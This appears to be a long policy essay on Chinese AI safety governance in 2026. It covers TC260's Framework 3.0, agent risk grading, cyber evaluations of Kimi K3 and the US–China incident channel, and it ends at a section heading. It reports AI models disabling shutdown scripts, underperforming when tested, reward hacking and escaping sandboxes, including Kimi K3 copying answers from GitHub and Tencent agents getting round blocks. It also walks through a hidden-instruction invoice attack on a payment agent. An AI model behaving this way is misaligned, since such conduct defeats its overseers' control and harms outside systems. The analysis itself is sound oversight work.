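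Testing how well a model can hack, and repairing the flaws it finds, helps against both dangers, because a criminal with an AI tool and an AI agent that has escaped its sandbox could use the same flaw in WeChat. But much depends on who learns of the flaw first. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that Chen's ministry gets access to those reports. The ministry also breaks into foreign computers, so it has a reason to leave some flaws open.

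An audit trail of every command an agent ran would have helped investigators reconstruct July's intrusion, and it would also help them catch a person who ordered an attack. Safety requires a detailed record of what agents do to other systems, but it rarely requires a permanent file on what citizens ask a chatbot. If the record also includes each user's name and questions, the police can use it to find out who has been asking about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

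Tracing AI-made content does much less to address loss of control, because an AI agent can break into a server without publishing anything. It helps against fraud and faked news, and democracies want it for the same reasons. Most viewers need only a label showing that a clip came from an AI tool. Tracing the clip to the person who made it can help catch fraudsters, but it can also expose satirists.

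Filters that stop a model from criticising the Party serve only political control. They would not have stopped any step of the July intrusion. They also don't distinguish false rumours from embarrassing facts, and Chen's phrase "harmful information" covers both.

Policing rumours can make a dangerous AI system harder to stop. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private WeChat group about a new illness that resembled SARS. Police reprimanded him for making false statements, and withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of Covid-19. The first warning of an AI accident may well come from an engineer who tells friends that a company's agents have escaped its control, and that engineer could face the same accusation.

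## China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and loss of human control

On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay appeared, a Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English. The framework describes AI models that deceive their testers and break into outside computers, and it discusses whether humans could lose control of the technology, a danger Chen had left out. It also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

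### A voluntary document with official backing

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, writes China's information security standards. It drafted the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from research institutes, companies and the administration's technical support centre, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026).

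Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that it is a "benchmark" that regulators may use when they oversee AI products. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) contains excerpts from the interview.

A benchmark can become hard to avoid in China. TC260's safety requirements for generative AI services, published in February 2024, were formally only technical guidance. Under one of them, developers should keep at least 500 questions that a model ought to refuse, and make sure it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. But developers must register a chatbot with the regulator before opening it to the public, and the regulator expects them to show that they have met the requirements.

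Framework 3.0 is much more general. Officials could not hold a company to the framework's passages on loss of control until someone turned them into tests that a model can pass or fail. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical support centre, admitted in CNR's *Key Points of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that China still lacked routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

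### How the warning changed in three years

TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, and its warnings about loss of control have become less hypothetical. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, came out on 9 September 2024. According to The Straits Times, it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Self-awareness is not necessary. Computer worms have been copying themselves across networks without it since the 1980s.

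The second version, of 15 September 2025, added a possible mechanism, in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it begins to gather resources and copy itself. The leap matters because testers have a fair chance of catching a dangerous ability that grows slowly, but could miss one that appears between two tests. The drafters also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governing principle, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained was about threats to human survival.

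The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn by themselves, optimise themselves and improve recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can foresee and control.

Amodei had made a similar claim two days earlier, writing that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. The preface gives no measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and it leaves open whether people will lose control. But an official Chinese body that had earlier imagined a distant machine with a will of its own is now describing a process it believes has begun.

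### Loss of control in all three classes of risk

The drafters sort the risks of AI into three classes:

1. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, including models, algorithms, data and computing facilities.
2. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI, or when agents and robots act in the world.
3. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and possibly AI's escape from human control.

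The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists escape in its third class of risks, but describes behaviour that could lead to it in the other two. Inherent risks include that a model trying to complete a task may obtain system privileges without permission, get around its safeguards, deceive evaluators or hide what it can do. Application risks include that an agent with a legitimate task may start a cyberattack nobody ordered.

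The framework supports this with cases. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. This matches a 2025 experiment in which the American group Palisade Research found OpenAI's o3 model doing the same. Other models deliberately performed worse once they had detected that they were being tested. Others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out and entered real outside systems. This last case is almost certainly July's intrusion, though the framework does not name OpenAI.

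Framework 3.0 gives a more balanced account of open-weight models than Chinese companies' advertising does. According to the framework, outsiders find it hard to audit a closed model's safeguards, but users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy.

Framework 3.0 also lists American-style export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain, though without naming the United States. Listing a chip shortage alongside a model that refuses to shut down looks less odd in Chinese, because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Foreign readers could therefore overestimate how much of the document is about AI safety in Hubinger's sense.

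### Innovation first, within a limit

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 calls innovation the first priority and preventing risk its starting point and goal. The Communist Party has called development its first priority since 2002, so almost any Chinese policy document would include some version of the phrase, as the 2024 framework did.

AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 calls for officials to be tolerant of new technology and to use regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a company can make mistakes without the usual penalties. These are different from the closed environments, also called sandboxes, in which labs test agents. The "bottom line" for this tolerance is that officials should act promptly against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security or human survival and development. The framework also calls for research into common norms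 for catastrophic AI risks.

The last of the five principles calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to prevent any loss of human control over AI, especially agents. It does not include a power to halt training runs, which Amodei asked Congress to create in November. A government that thought the bottom line was near could use these principles to justify a slowdown, but none of them recommends one.

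### Grading an office agent

Framework 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* noted. These principles form Appendix 1 of Framework 3.0. The grade depends on the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, and a higher grade calls for stronger safeguards.

Suppose a firm of 40 people gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account so that it can answer suppliers and pay their bills. The setting is fairly risky, because the firm may never recover a mistaken payment. The agent is also fairly capable, since it plans several steps and carries them out without asking. But only one small firm uses it, so a middle grade seems reasonable. The grade should be high if the same agent paid bills for 200,000 firms, because one flaw could empty thousands of accounts in a morning, and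 low if it could only draft emails for a person to send.

Appendix 2, the longest of the three, is a framework for managing the risks of agents. TC260 had already published a 90-page report on the subject that identified 11 threats. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, that report was mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks, but it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

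The main text of Framework 3.0 divides agent risks into four kinds, which the table applies to the small firm. Most of the safeguards come from a separate guide to AI assistants that Xinhua's website published in June with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

| Kind of risk | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief steals the agent's login and makes payments | Give the agent only the access it needs, with a low spending limit |
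| Reasoning and planning | Told to clear overdue bills, the agent pays one that the firm disputes | A person approves every payment |
| Tools and execution | A tampered plug-in changes an account number | A gateway checks each use of a tool, and risky steps run in a sandbox |
| Memory | False bank details planted in March lead to a wrong payment in June | Separate, encrypted memory that outsiders cannot alter |

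In one possible attack, a criminal emails an invoice with hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks and wants its money today. The agent reads the text as an instruction and prepares a payment to the criminal's account. A filter on incoming messages may catch the hidden text. If it doesn't, the gateway can stop the payment because the account is new, and the bookkeeper can phone the supplier before approving it. If all these checks fail, the spending limit caps the loss, and a complete log helps the firm find out what happened.

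Human approval is the most expensive of these. The June guide would make it compulsory for all financial operations. At a minute per payment, a bookkeeper could approve 40 payments a day in 40 minutes, but a company with 4,000 a day would need more than eight people working full-time. It would probably hire fewer, and they would start approving payments without reading them.

The guide also makes two proposals that would not save a small firm money. It recommends ideological review of assistants that work for the government, and it suggests that developers build Xinhua's own reporting into their products as a trusted source of knowledge.

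Grading of this kind suits office software much better than the systems Hubinger fears, because it depends on how people use a product, and nobody outside the lab is using an unreleased model. In July OpenAI's agents were taking a test inside the company. They had no customers and no commercial task, so they would have been rated low risk on two of the three dimensions, and only their ability would have raised the grade. An unreleased frontier model could be graded as safer than a popular homework helper if a regulator averages the three scores, but not if the worst score decides. The framework does include separate guidelines for people who develop models, so TC260 gives some advice for the period before release.

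### What binds Chinese companies

In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Framework 3.0 and the June guide both belong near the voluntary end.

The government's guidelines on agents carry more weight. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission (which does economic planning) and the industry ministry issued them in May, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Under the guidelines, developers should get better at noticing, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

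The Straits Times wrote that the guidelines "require" this of developers, which may give the wrong impression. Chinese ministries use "implementation opinions" mainly to tell officials and industries what they want, and such documents normally carry no fines of their own. A company that ignored these guidelines would displease three powerful regulators but would not necessarily break the law. According to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines are also partly meant to carry out the "AI+" plan, the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy.

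Xi's statement in July binds companies even less directly, since a speech creates no legal duty. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending for the first time, he said that AI should "always remain under human control", a demand he repeated in Washington in September, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. The statement still shows officials what they can safely spend time and money on, and a regulator who wants to test models for dangerous autonomy can now quote the president.

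Xi also told the authorities to watch "intrinsic and derivative" risks, which are two of TC260's three classes. His speechwriters may have taken the terms from the committee, or both may have had the same advisers. In September TC260 ended its principle on loss of control with almost the same words Xi had used in July. This suggests that the concern extends beyond a few engineers on a standards committee.

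The rules that have legal force mostly concern matters other than loss of human control. The 2023 regulations on generative AI mainly cover illegal content, personal data and users' rights, and rules that took effect in September 2025 require companies to label AI-generated material. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to mention AI, but the revision gave companies no new duties on frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, and a guide to handling AI emergencies barely mentioned those risks.

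So a Chinese developer whose chatbot insults the Party is in much more legal trouble than one whose agent gets out of a sandbox and does no damage. If the agent breaks into another company's systems, laws against hacking may apply, but only after the event. In May Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the frontier models it monitors, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Developers work hardest on what their regulators and customers check, but Chinese law cannot fully explain the difference, because Concordia AI also tests American models.

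Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster that the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The accord Trump signed two weeks later similarly included internal monitors and outside auditors. China would involve regulators more, but neither country had legally required such checks for frontier models.

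### Whether Beijing accepted the American warnings

Guo complained of fearmongering on the day the framework appeared. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) described Beijing as "quietly releasing" its own framework while rejecting a slowdown led by the United States. The timing could give the impression that Beijing had publicly rejected the Americans' warnings while accepting them in substance.

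TC260 presented the framework publicly at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, the event where it had also presented the earlier versions. The framework was not a reply to Amodei's essay, which had been out for less than two days, too little time to write, clear and translate 130 pages. Premier Li Qiang had already warned in June that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). On 10 September, two days before the essay, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks".

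The framework seems to respond to events in the United States, specifically July's intrusion and the experiments before it, rather than September's warnings. TC260 has different interests from Anthropic's and is not planning to sell shares in an AI company. It drew a similar worry from the same cases, which is evidence against the theory that Anthropic invented the danger to sell its products. This is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because TC260 and Anthropic could have misread those cases in the same way.

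TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 treats the three claims from September differently. It accepts that AI might escape human control and that some risks threaten human survival, but its preface and principles give no probability or date and do not call for a slowdown. Someone could agree with all five principles and still think that Hubinger's ten per cent is far too high.

The broadcaster asked Wen about American calls to slow down and the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. According to Huaqiao's *News 1+1* transcript (2026), he called the argument one-sided and said there was no necessary connection between China's progress and American security. He did not say whether AI development should slow down everywhere. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American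 firms. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, attributed this to Beijing's wish for an equal say when countries set AI standards. Like Guo's call for "true multilateralism", this objection concerns who makes the rules and does not deny the danger.

### How specialists read the frameworks

Some analysts take the documents seriously. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treated the second version as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, and found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. It also found the proposed remedies much weaker than the descriptions of catastrophe. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* had already noted the first version's substantial treatment of frontier risks.

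Others focus more on what Chinese institutions gain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that yearly updates keep the Cyberspace Administration influential in AI policy, and compared the first version to a declaration. This plausibly explains why the regulator wants a new version every year, but not why the passages on loss of control have become more specific. The regulator could have kept its influence by writing more about other risks, such as deepfakes.

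Some American sceptics suspect that Beijing's talk of safety is meant for foreigners. One analyst said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. McGuire also doubts Beijing's good faith. Well over half of Framework 3.0 is in English, which does suggest that TC260 wants foreigners to read it. But these criticisms are about negotiations, and Beijing has selfish reasons to worry about Chinese companies' AI agents, whatever it promises Washington.

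Perhaps the best evidence against reading too much into the framework comes from inside China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very general AI could escape control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded in May, a specialist said AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but the government had not made up its mind about it.

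This still seemed roughly right in the autumn. Concordia AI's September and October briefs mention a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and limits on Kimi's usefulness for cyberattacks. These changes are real, but the companies may have made them because of July's intrusion or their customers' worries rather than anything TC260 wrote. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If that law requires companies to test whether frontier models can escape their sandboxes, and lets regulators stop the release of any that can, the signalling theory will be much harder to defend.

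## Huawei's chairman and whether Chinese AI is too weak to be dangerous

On 17 September, three days after TC260 published Framework 3.0, a reporter at Huawei's annual Connect conference in Shanghai asked Eric Xu about the American calls for a slowdown. Xu is Huawei's rotating chairman, a post that senior executives take turns holding. He suggested that Chinese developers might not yet be able to feel the dangers that Americans were describing.

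Xu replied that the leading American developers had so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know where they are", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). He suggested that they could perhaps perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. Chinese developers therefore "may need to speed up their pace", he said, until they "could also feel the risks". He added that it was necessary to balance developing AI against managing its risks.

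Huawei released its own record of the session on 5 October. In the summary on the Chinese technology site IT Home, Xu also said most Chinese models were open, which made their progress fairly transparent. He thought Chinese developers might come to share the Americans' opinion once they could feel the risks.

Xu objected only to slowing down in China. He did not deny that AI could be dangerous or question anyone's motives, and he hedged nearly every sentence. Press coverage dropped some of the hedging. Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, noted that in the New York Post's version Chinese researchers "must" go faster. Stan also noted that on the same day Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked Chinese labs to help pace frontier AI development.

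### The assumption behind "speed up"

Xu's reasoning depends on the unstated assumption that these risks appear only above some level of capability and that Chinese models are still below it.

For some risks this is plainly true. A model that cannot break into a well-defended computer cannot hijack the internet. Other risks require much less capability. An agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones without being very intelligent. The number of agents also matters, and Huawei itself expects as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035, or about 100 for every person alive. If only one in a billion did something harmful on a given day, there would be 900 incidents that day.

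Even if the assumption is right, it is odd to recommend hurrying towards a danger in order to feel it. The best argument for this is Amodei's point that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth pausing to study. Xu could say the same of Chinese models now. But American labs in 2023 had nobody ahead of them to learn from, whereas Chinese labs can read what OpenAI published about July's intrusion. They could learn more if American labs shared more, as Thorbecke wants.

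Xu also has to assume that the first signs of danger will be mild. July's intrusion supports him, since it did little damage. But TC260's 2025 framework raised the possibility of a sudden leap in capability, and a developer who passed the threshold that way might get no mild warning.

Huawei has an interest in faster AI development, which would bring the company more orders. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of computing equipment for AI developers, in a market for AI chips worth about $50 billion. But Xu said separately on the same day that Huawei could not make enough AI equipment for its customers at home. Chinese labs would therefore have trouble taking his advice even if they wanted to.

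### How far behind the Chinese models are

The most careful public comparison covers only the ability to break into computers, but Amodei's forecast depends on that ability. In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results as *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated them in August.

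They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American score on ExploitBench comes from National Business Daily's *Kimi K3 "Escapes" to GitHub to "Copy the Answers"* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the same results.

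| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model power to run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

The second row matters most for Xu's argument. An attacker who can run any code on a machine effectively controls it, and Kimi never managed to do this with Chrome. A botnet that took over much of the internet would have to defeat software like Chrome, which skilled engineers constantly maintain and update. On this evidence, Kimi could not have built such a botnet in July.

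Kimi did better against a weaker target. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models managed six or seven. If one in ten is its true success rate, an attacker who tried ten such networks would have about a 65 per cent chance of fully breaching at least one. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with a foothold inside the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

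The figures also overstate the gap between what criminals can do with the American models and what they can do with Kimi. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Kimi's safeguards were on during the tests, and they did not stop it from attempting any of this. A criminal may get more use out of a weaker model that complies than a stronger one that refuses.

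AISI has also estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model matches on cyber tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI warned that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

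The gap in general ability looks smaller still. In *Import AI 465*, his newsletter on AI research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) found that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the major benchmarks. He also noticed some brittleness, which often means that a model does worse on unfamiliar work than its scores suggest. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so Clark is not a neutral judge, but his assessment was fairly generous.

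All of these measurements date from the summer, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and before the staged release of GLM-5.3 in China, so the gap may have widened or narrowed since. If it is still between five and ten months, Chinese models will reach the level of the models that broke into Hugging Face between December 2026 and May 2027, even if Chinese developers don't speed up.

### Kimi K3 and the copied answers

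In early August Frontier Security, an American company, reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox during a test of its hacking skills. The model was supposed to solve the problems using only what was in the sandbox, but it reached GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and copied the answers.

Press reports disagree about whose test this was. Reuters wrote in September, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Kimi had bypassed "a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox", while Thorbecke credited the finding to Frontier Security. Both are right in a way, because Frontier Security ran the test using Inspect, free software written by AISI. Reuters had been clearer in August, when it described the environment as "developed by" the British institute, a description carried in The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. AISI's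 joint evaluation of Kimi with CAISI was a separate exercise two weeks earlier.

The two organisations then argued about who was at fault. Frontier Security said it had used Inspect's default settings. A spokesperson for AISI called this "inaccurate and irresponsible", saying that users have to configure the software for their own needs and that Frontier Security had done so wrongly. Yaron Singer, who runs Frontier Security, answered that the sandbox had a hole and that Kimi had also chosen to exploit it. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, treated the dispute as one about the model's guardrails as well as the sandbox.

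Singer's point holds even if AISI is right about the settings, because people will go on misconfiguring sandboxes and it matters what a model does when it finds a way out. But it is not clear how firmly anyone had told Kimi to stay inside the sandbox. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of the security company Gray Swan, was not surprised by the result. He told reporters that a model with a goal and no very clear limits may find its own route to the answer. Frontier Security's researchers expected other strong models with the same access to find the same shortcut.

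The outcome was much less serious than July's intrusion because Kimi didn't break into anyone's systems. Wang Tiezhen, who used to work for Hugging Face in the Asia-Pacific region, told National Business Daily that the model had only fetched information through a connection that was already open, and had shown no attacking behaviour. The newspaper describes a single finding, and its account doesn't show how often Kimi cheats on tests.

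Singer went further in a Bloomberg interview, carried in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), saying that Kimi's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". The official tests support him on the guardrails but not on "very good", at least by comparison with the best American models. The copied answers don't establish either point, because looking up answers doesn't demonstrate an ability to hack.

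### Tencent's agents and the zoo

A group of volunteers who call themselves the Swarmchasers noticed the agents in the Tencent cloud incident at work on the open web, not in an outside test of a model. The group meets on the chat service Discord, and by September it had traced activity by agents believed to be OpenAI's to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

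*We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report dated 4 October, described agents trying to find out from Amap, the mapping service of Tencent's rival Alibaba, which entrances most people use at Chinese parks, museums and zoos. Up to 14 were running at once. The researchers saw no sign that the agents were communicating, so they called them a "fleet" instead of a swarm.

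When Amap blocked their ordinary requests, the agents looked for other ways to get the data. The Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. Downing (2026), in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, reported 1,810 scans in one day, more than one a minute. Most attempts failed or returned a login screen or a blank page. A few produced real data, including visitor arrivals at Chengdu Zoo, though the researchers could not tell whether any agent had read it. They found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defences against automated visitors.

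Tencent answered on 16 October. It said that it used the agents to evaluate other companies' models, that its own Hunyuan models had not produced the activity, and that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control of network access and closer monitoring of agents. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba declined to comment.

Tencent's statement, as reported, did not identify the misbehaving model. Perez and colleagues had thought the fleet probably belonged to Tencent's Hunyuan division. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, but the researchers were almost certain they were not. The case is therefore good evidence about how a Chinese company supervised its agents but weak evidence about how Chinese models behave, and Thorbecke's phrase "rogue Chinese AI" conflates the two.

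Tencent supervised the fleet poorly. The agents paused for about eight hours on 5 October, soon after the Swarmchasers published, then started again and kept going for three more days. Either nobody at Tencent was watching, or someone was and saw no problem. Amir (2026) reports in *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* that the researchers hid a message where the agents would find it, and that the agents wrote back. Agents that reply to a stranger's message might also obey one, including one meant to cause harm.

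None of this required a frontier model. An agent with a routine question to answer met an obstacle and kept trying to get round it. OpenAI's agents did much the same in July, but were far more skilled at breaking in.

### What Chinese developers already notice

Xu's claim was about perception, so the most direct evidence against it comes from Chinese developers. Moonshot declined to comment on Frontier Security's test, but its engineers had discussed the problem in the technical report they published with Kimi K3 on 27 July. They wrote that as agents become more capable and their tasks get harder, the agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may attempt "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In early experiments, the agents' unexpected actions had crashed the test machines several times, and Moonshot moved the agents into a more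 strongly isolated environment.

This was a minor engineering problem compared with what Hubinger fears, but it is an early form of the same thing, because an agent was pursuing a goal in ways its makers had not foreseen. Moonshot's engineers encountered it at their present level of capability and expected it to get worse as capability increased.

DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has made a similar warning in a recent paper he co-wrote, which calls agent behaviour potentially "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. She quotes only that word and reports no experiment or figure, so the paper is useful here mainly as a sign of what the head of a leading Chinese lab is willing to say. The word could also mean either that agents make mistakes or that they hide what they are doing. The July experience was of the second kind, and a company can reduce mistakes without reducing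 concealment.

Xu may still be right about the kind of risk he had in mind. A developer whose agents have only crashed a few machines has no direct experience of agents that coordinate an attack on another company. But engineers at Moonshot and DeepSeek had evidently seen enough to start worrying before they had a model as strong as OpenAI's.

### Recursive self-improvement under other names

According to Stan, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that AI progress was faster and closer to the frontier in the United States, so people in American labs "may see more dangerous things". Her comment supports Xu's position. She has also argued, seemingly to the contrary, that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

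The two are compatible. A runner can be behind the leader and still be closer than the leader thinks.

The point about terms is plausible. Chinese researchers often write about "self-evolving" agents, and an analyst who searched only for "recursive self-improvement" would miss much of that work. The preface to Framework 3.0 also describes a self-accelerating trend. There is some evidence from outside China too, since in July Clark saw "early signs of AI R&D" in connection with Kimi K3.

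But the different terms can lead readers to overestimate China's progress as well as underestimate it. Many agents that researchers call self-evolving improve only their own notes and tools. An agent that pays bills might record that one supplier always sends invoices twice, and make fewer mistakes the following month. Its underlying model has not changed, and it is no better at designing a successor. Amodei fears something closer to an agent that discovers a cheaper way to train the next model. To judge how far China has got, someone would have to sort the published papers into these two kinds of work and find out what the labs are doing that they have not published.

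Computing power also limits how fast the process could run in China, because testing a new training method takes chips, and Huawei cannot make enough of them. But a lab short of chips has more reason than most to want a method that needs fewer of them.

If Qian is right, the lag of five to ten months is a poor guide to the future because it only compares finished models. A lab whose AI is starting to do useful research could catch up faster than the past suggests. Xu's threshold would then come sooner, and outsiders looking for the wrong words might notice late.

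### Chinese models outside China

A weak model poses a different risk when it runs on thousands of companies' computers than when only a few people have it. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, so copies were already circulating when Frontier Security published its finding.

Many companies outside China use Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A blog post from the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). If a quarter of start-ups use open models, for example, that would be 20 per cent of all start-ups. Large companies use Chinese models too. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model.

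Suppose a small firm in Ohio builds a customer service agent on Kimi K3 and gives it access to the firm's order system. If the agent finds a way round a restriction and damages a supplier's records, the accident happens in Ohio, at the firm that chose the task and set the permissions. Moonshot may never hear about it, and neither Chinese inspectors nor the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside American labs would have been watching. Reuters reports that China is drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. The standard might make Chinese models safer before release, but it could not govern how the Ohio firm configures its order system.

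The same openness makes misuse harder to prevent, because Moonshot has no account to close if an attacker runs their own copy of the model. This is why AISI warned, in a passage Clark quotes, that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the safeguards of closed models.

Openness has also helped defenders. When Hugging Face's staff investigated July's intrusion, they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Openness also lets outsiders check how capable the models are, as Xu implied when he called Chinese progress transparent. Chatham House opposes a British ban on Chinese open models because it would most hurt firms that cannot afford the big American labs' prices. A ban would also do nothing about copies that criminals already have.

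Xu compared countries, as if the risks of Chinese AI would be felt in China. But people anywhere can run a Chinese model with open weights, so the first people harmed could easily be American, and they might be running a year-old model.

### Which dangers need a stronger model

Agents built on Chinese models already try to finish tasks or raise their scores in ways their operators did not intend, as Kimi K3's copied answers and Moonshot's own experience show. Kimi can also help a person attack a small, badly defended network, and its safeguards do not reliably prevent this.

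Nobody has reported a Chinese model breaking into another organisation's systems without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did. But Kimi has left a sandbox to get an answer, and in a separate test it completed an attack on a simulated company when instructed to. An agent that combined the two would carry out a smaller version of July's intrusion, probably against a firm with an old server and no security staff. This can't be ruled out at the present level of Chinese AI.

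Xu's assumption is much more plausible for the larger dangers. A model that failed on all 41 of the Chrome flaws could not take over the internet. There is also no evidence that any Chinese model could keep itself running against its owners' determined efforts to stop it, or carry out the research that would lead to superintelligence. American models have not shown that they can do that research either, so a Chinese lab that caught up tomorrow would feel roughly what OpenAI felt in July, not the danger of extinction.

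The small number of known serious incidents in China is only modestly reassuring, because it depends on who looks for them. An American company reported Kimi's escape, and volunteers on Discord found Tencent's agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their worst cases themselves, whereas half of China's leading developers had not published even safety test results. If a Chinese lab's agents had broken into a small company in August, there is a fair chance that nobody outside the lab would know.

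## The Trump–Xi summit and the channel for AI incidents

If a Chinese lab's AI agents broke into a foreign company, Beijing might learn of it long before Washington. Until September the two governments had no dedicated channel for sharing such news. They agreed to create one, along with a regular dialogue on AI, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September.

Before the talks on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", according to The New Indian Express's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". According to The Business Times, this was the first time the two leaders had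 jointly addressed the warnings from Silicon Valley.

Trump was right that Xi wasn't asking for a slowdown, an idea Chinese officials and state media had been rejecting for the previous ten days. But leaving AI as it is will keep it under human control only if the present precautions are good enough, and China's own Framework 3.0 gave reasons to doubt that they are.

### The two statements compared

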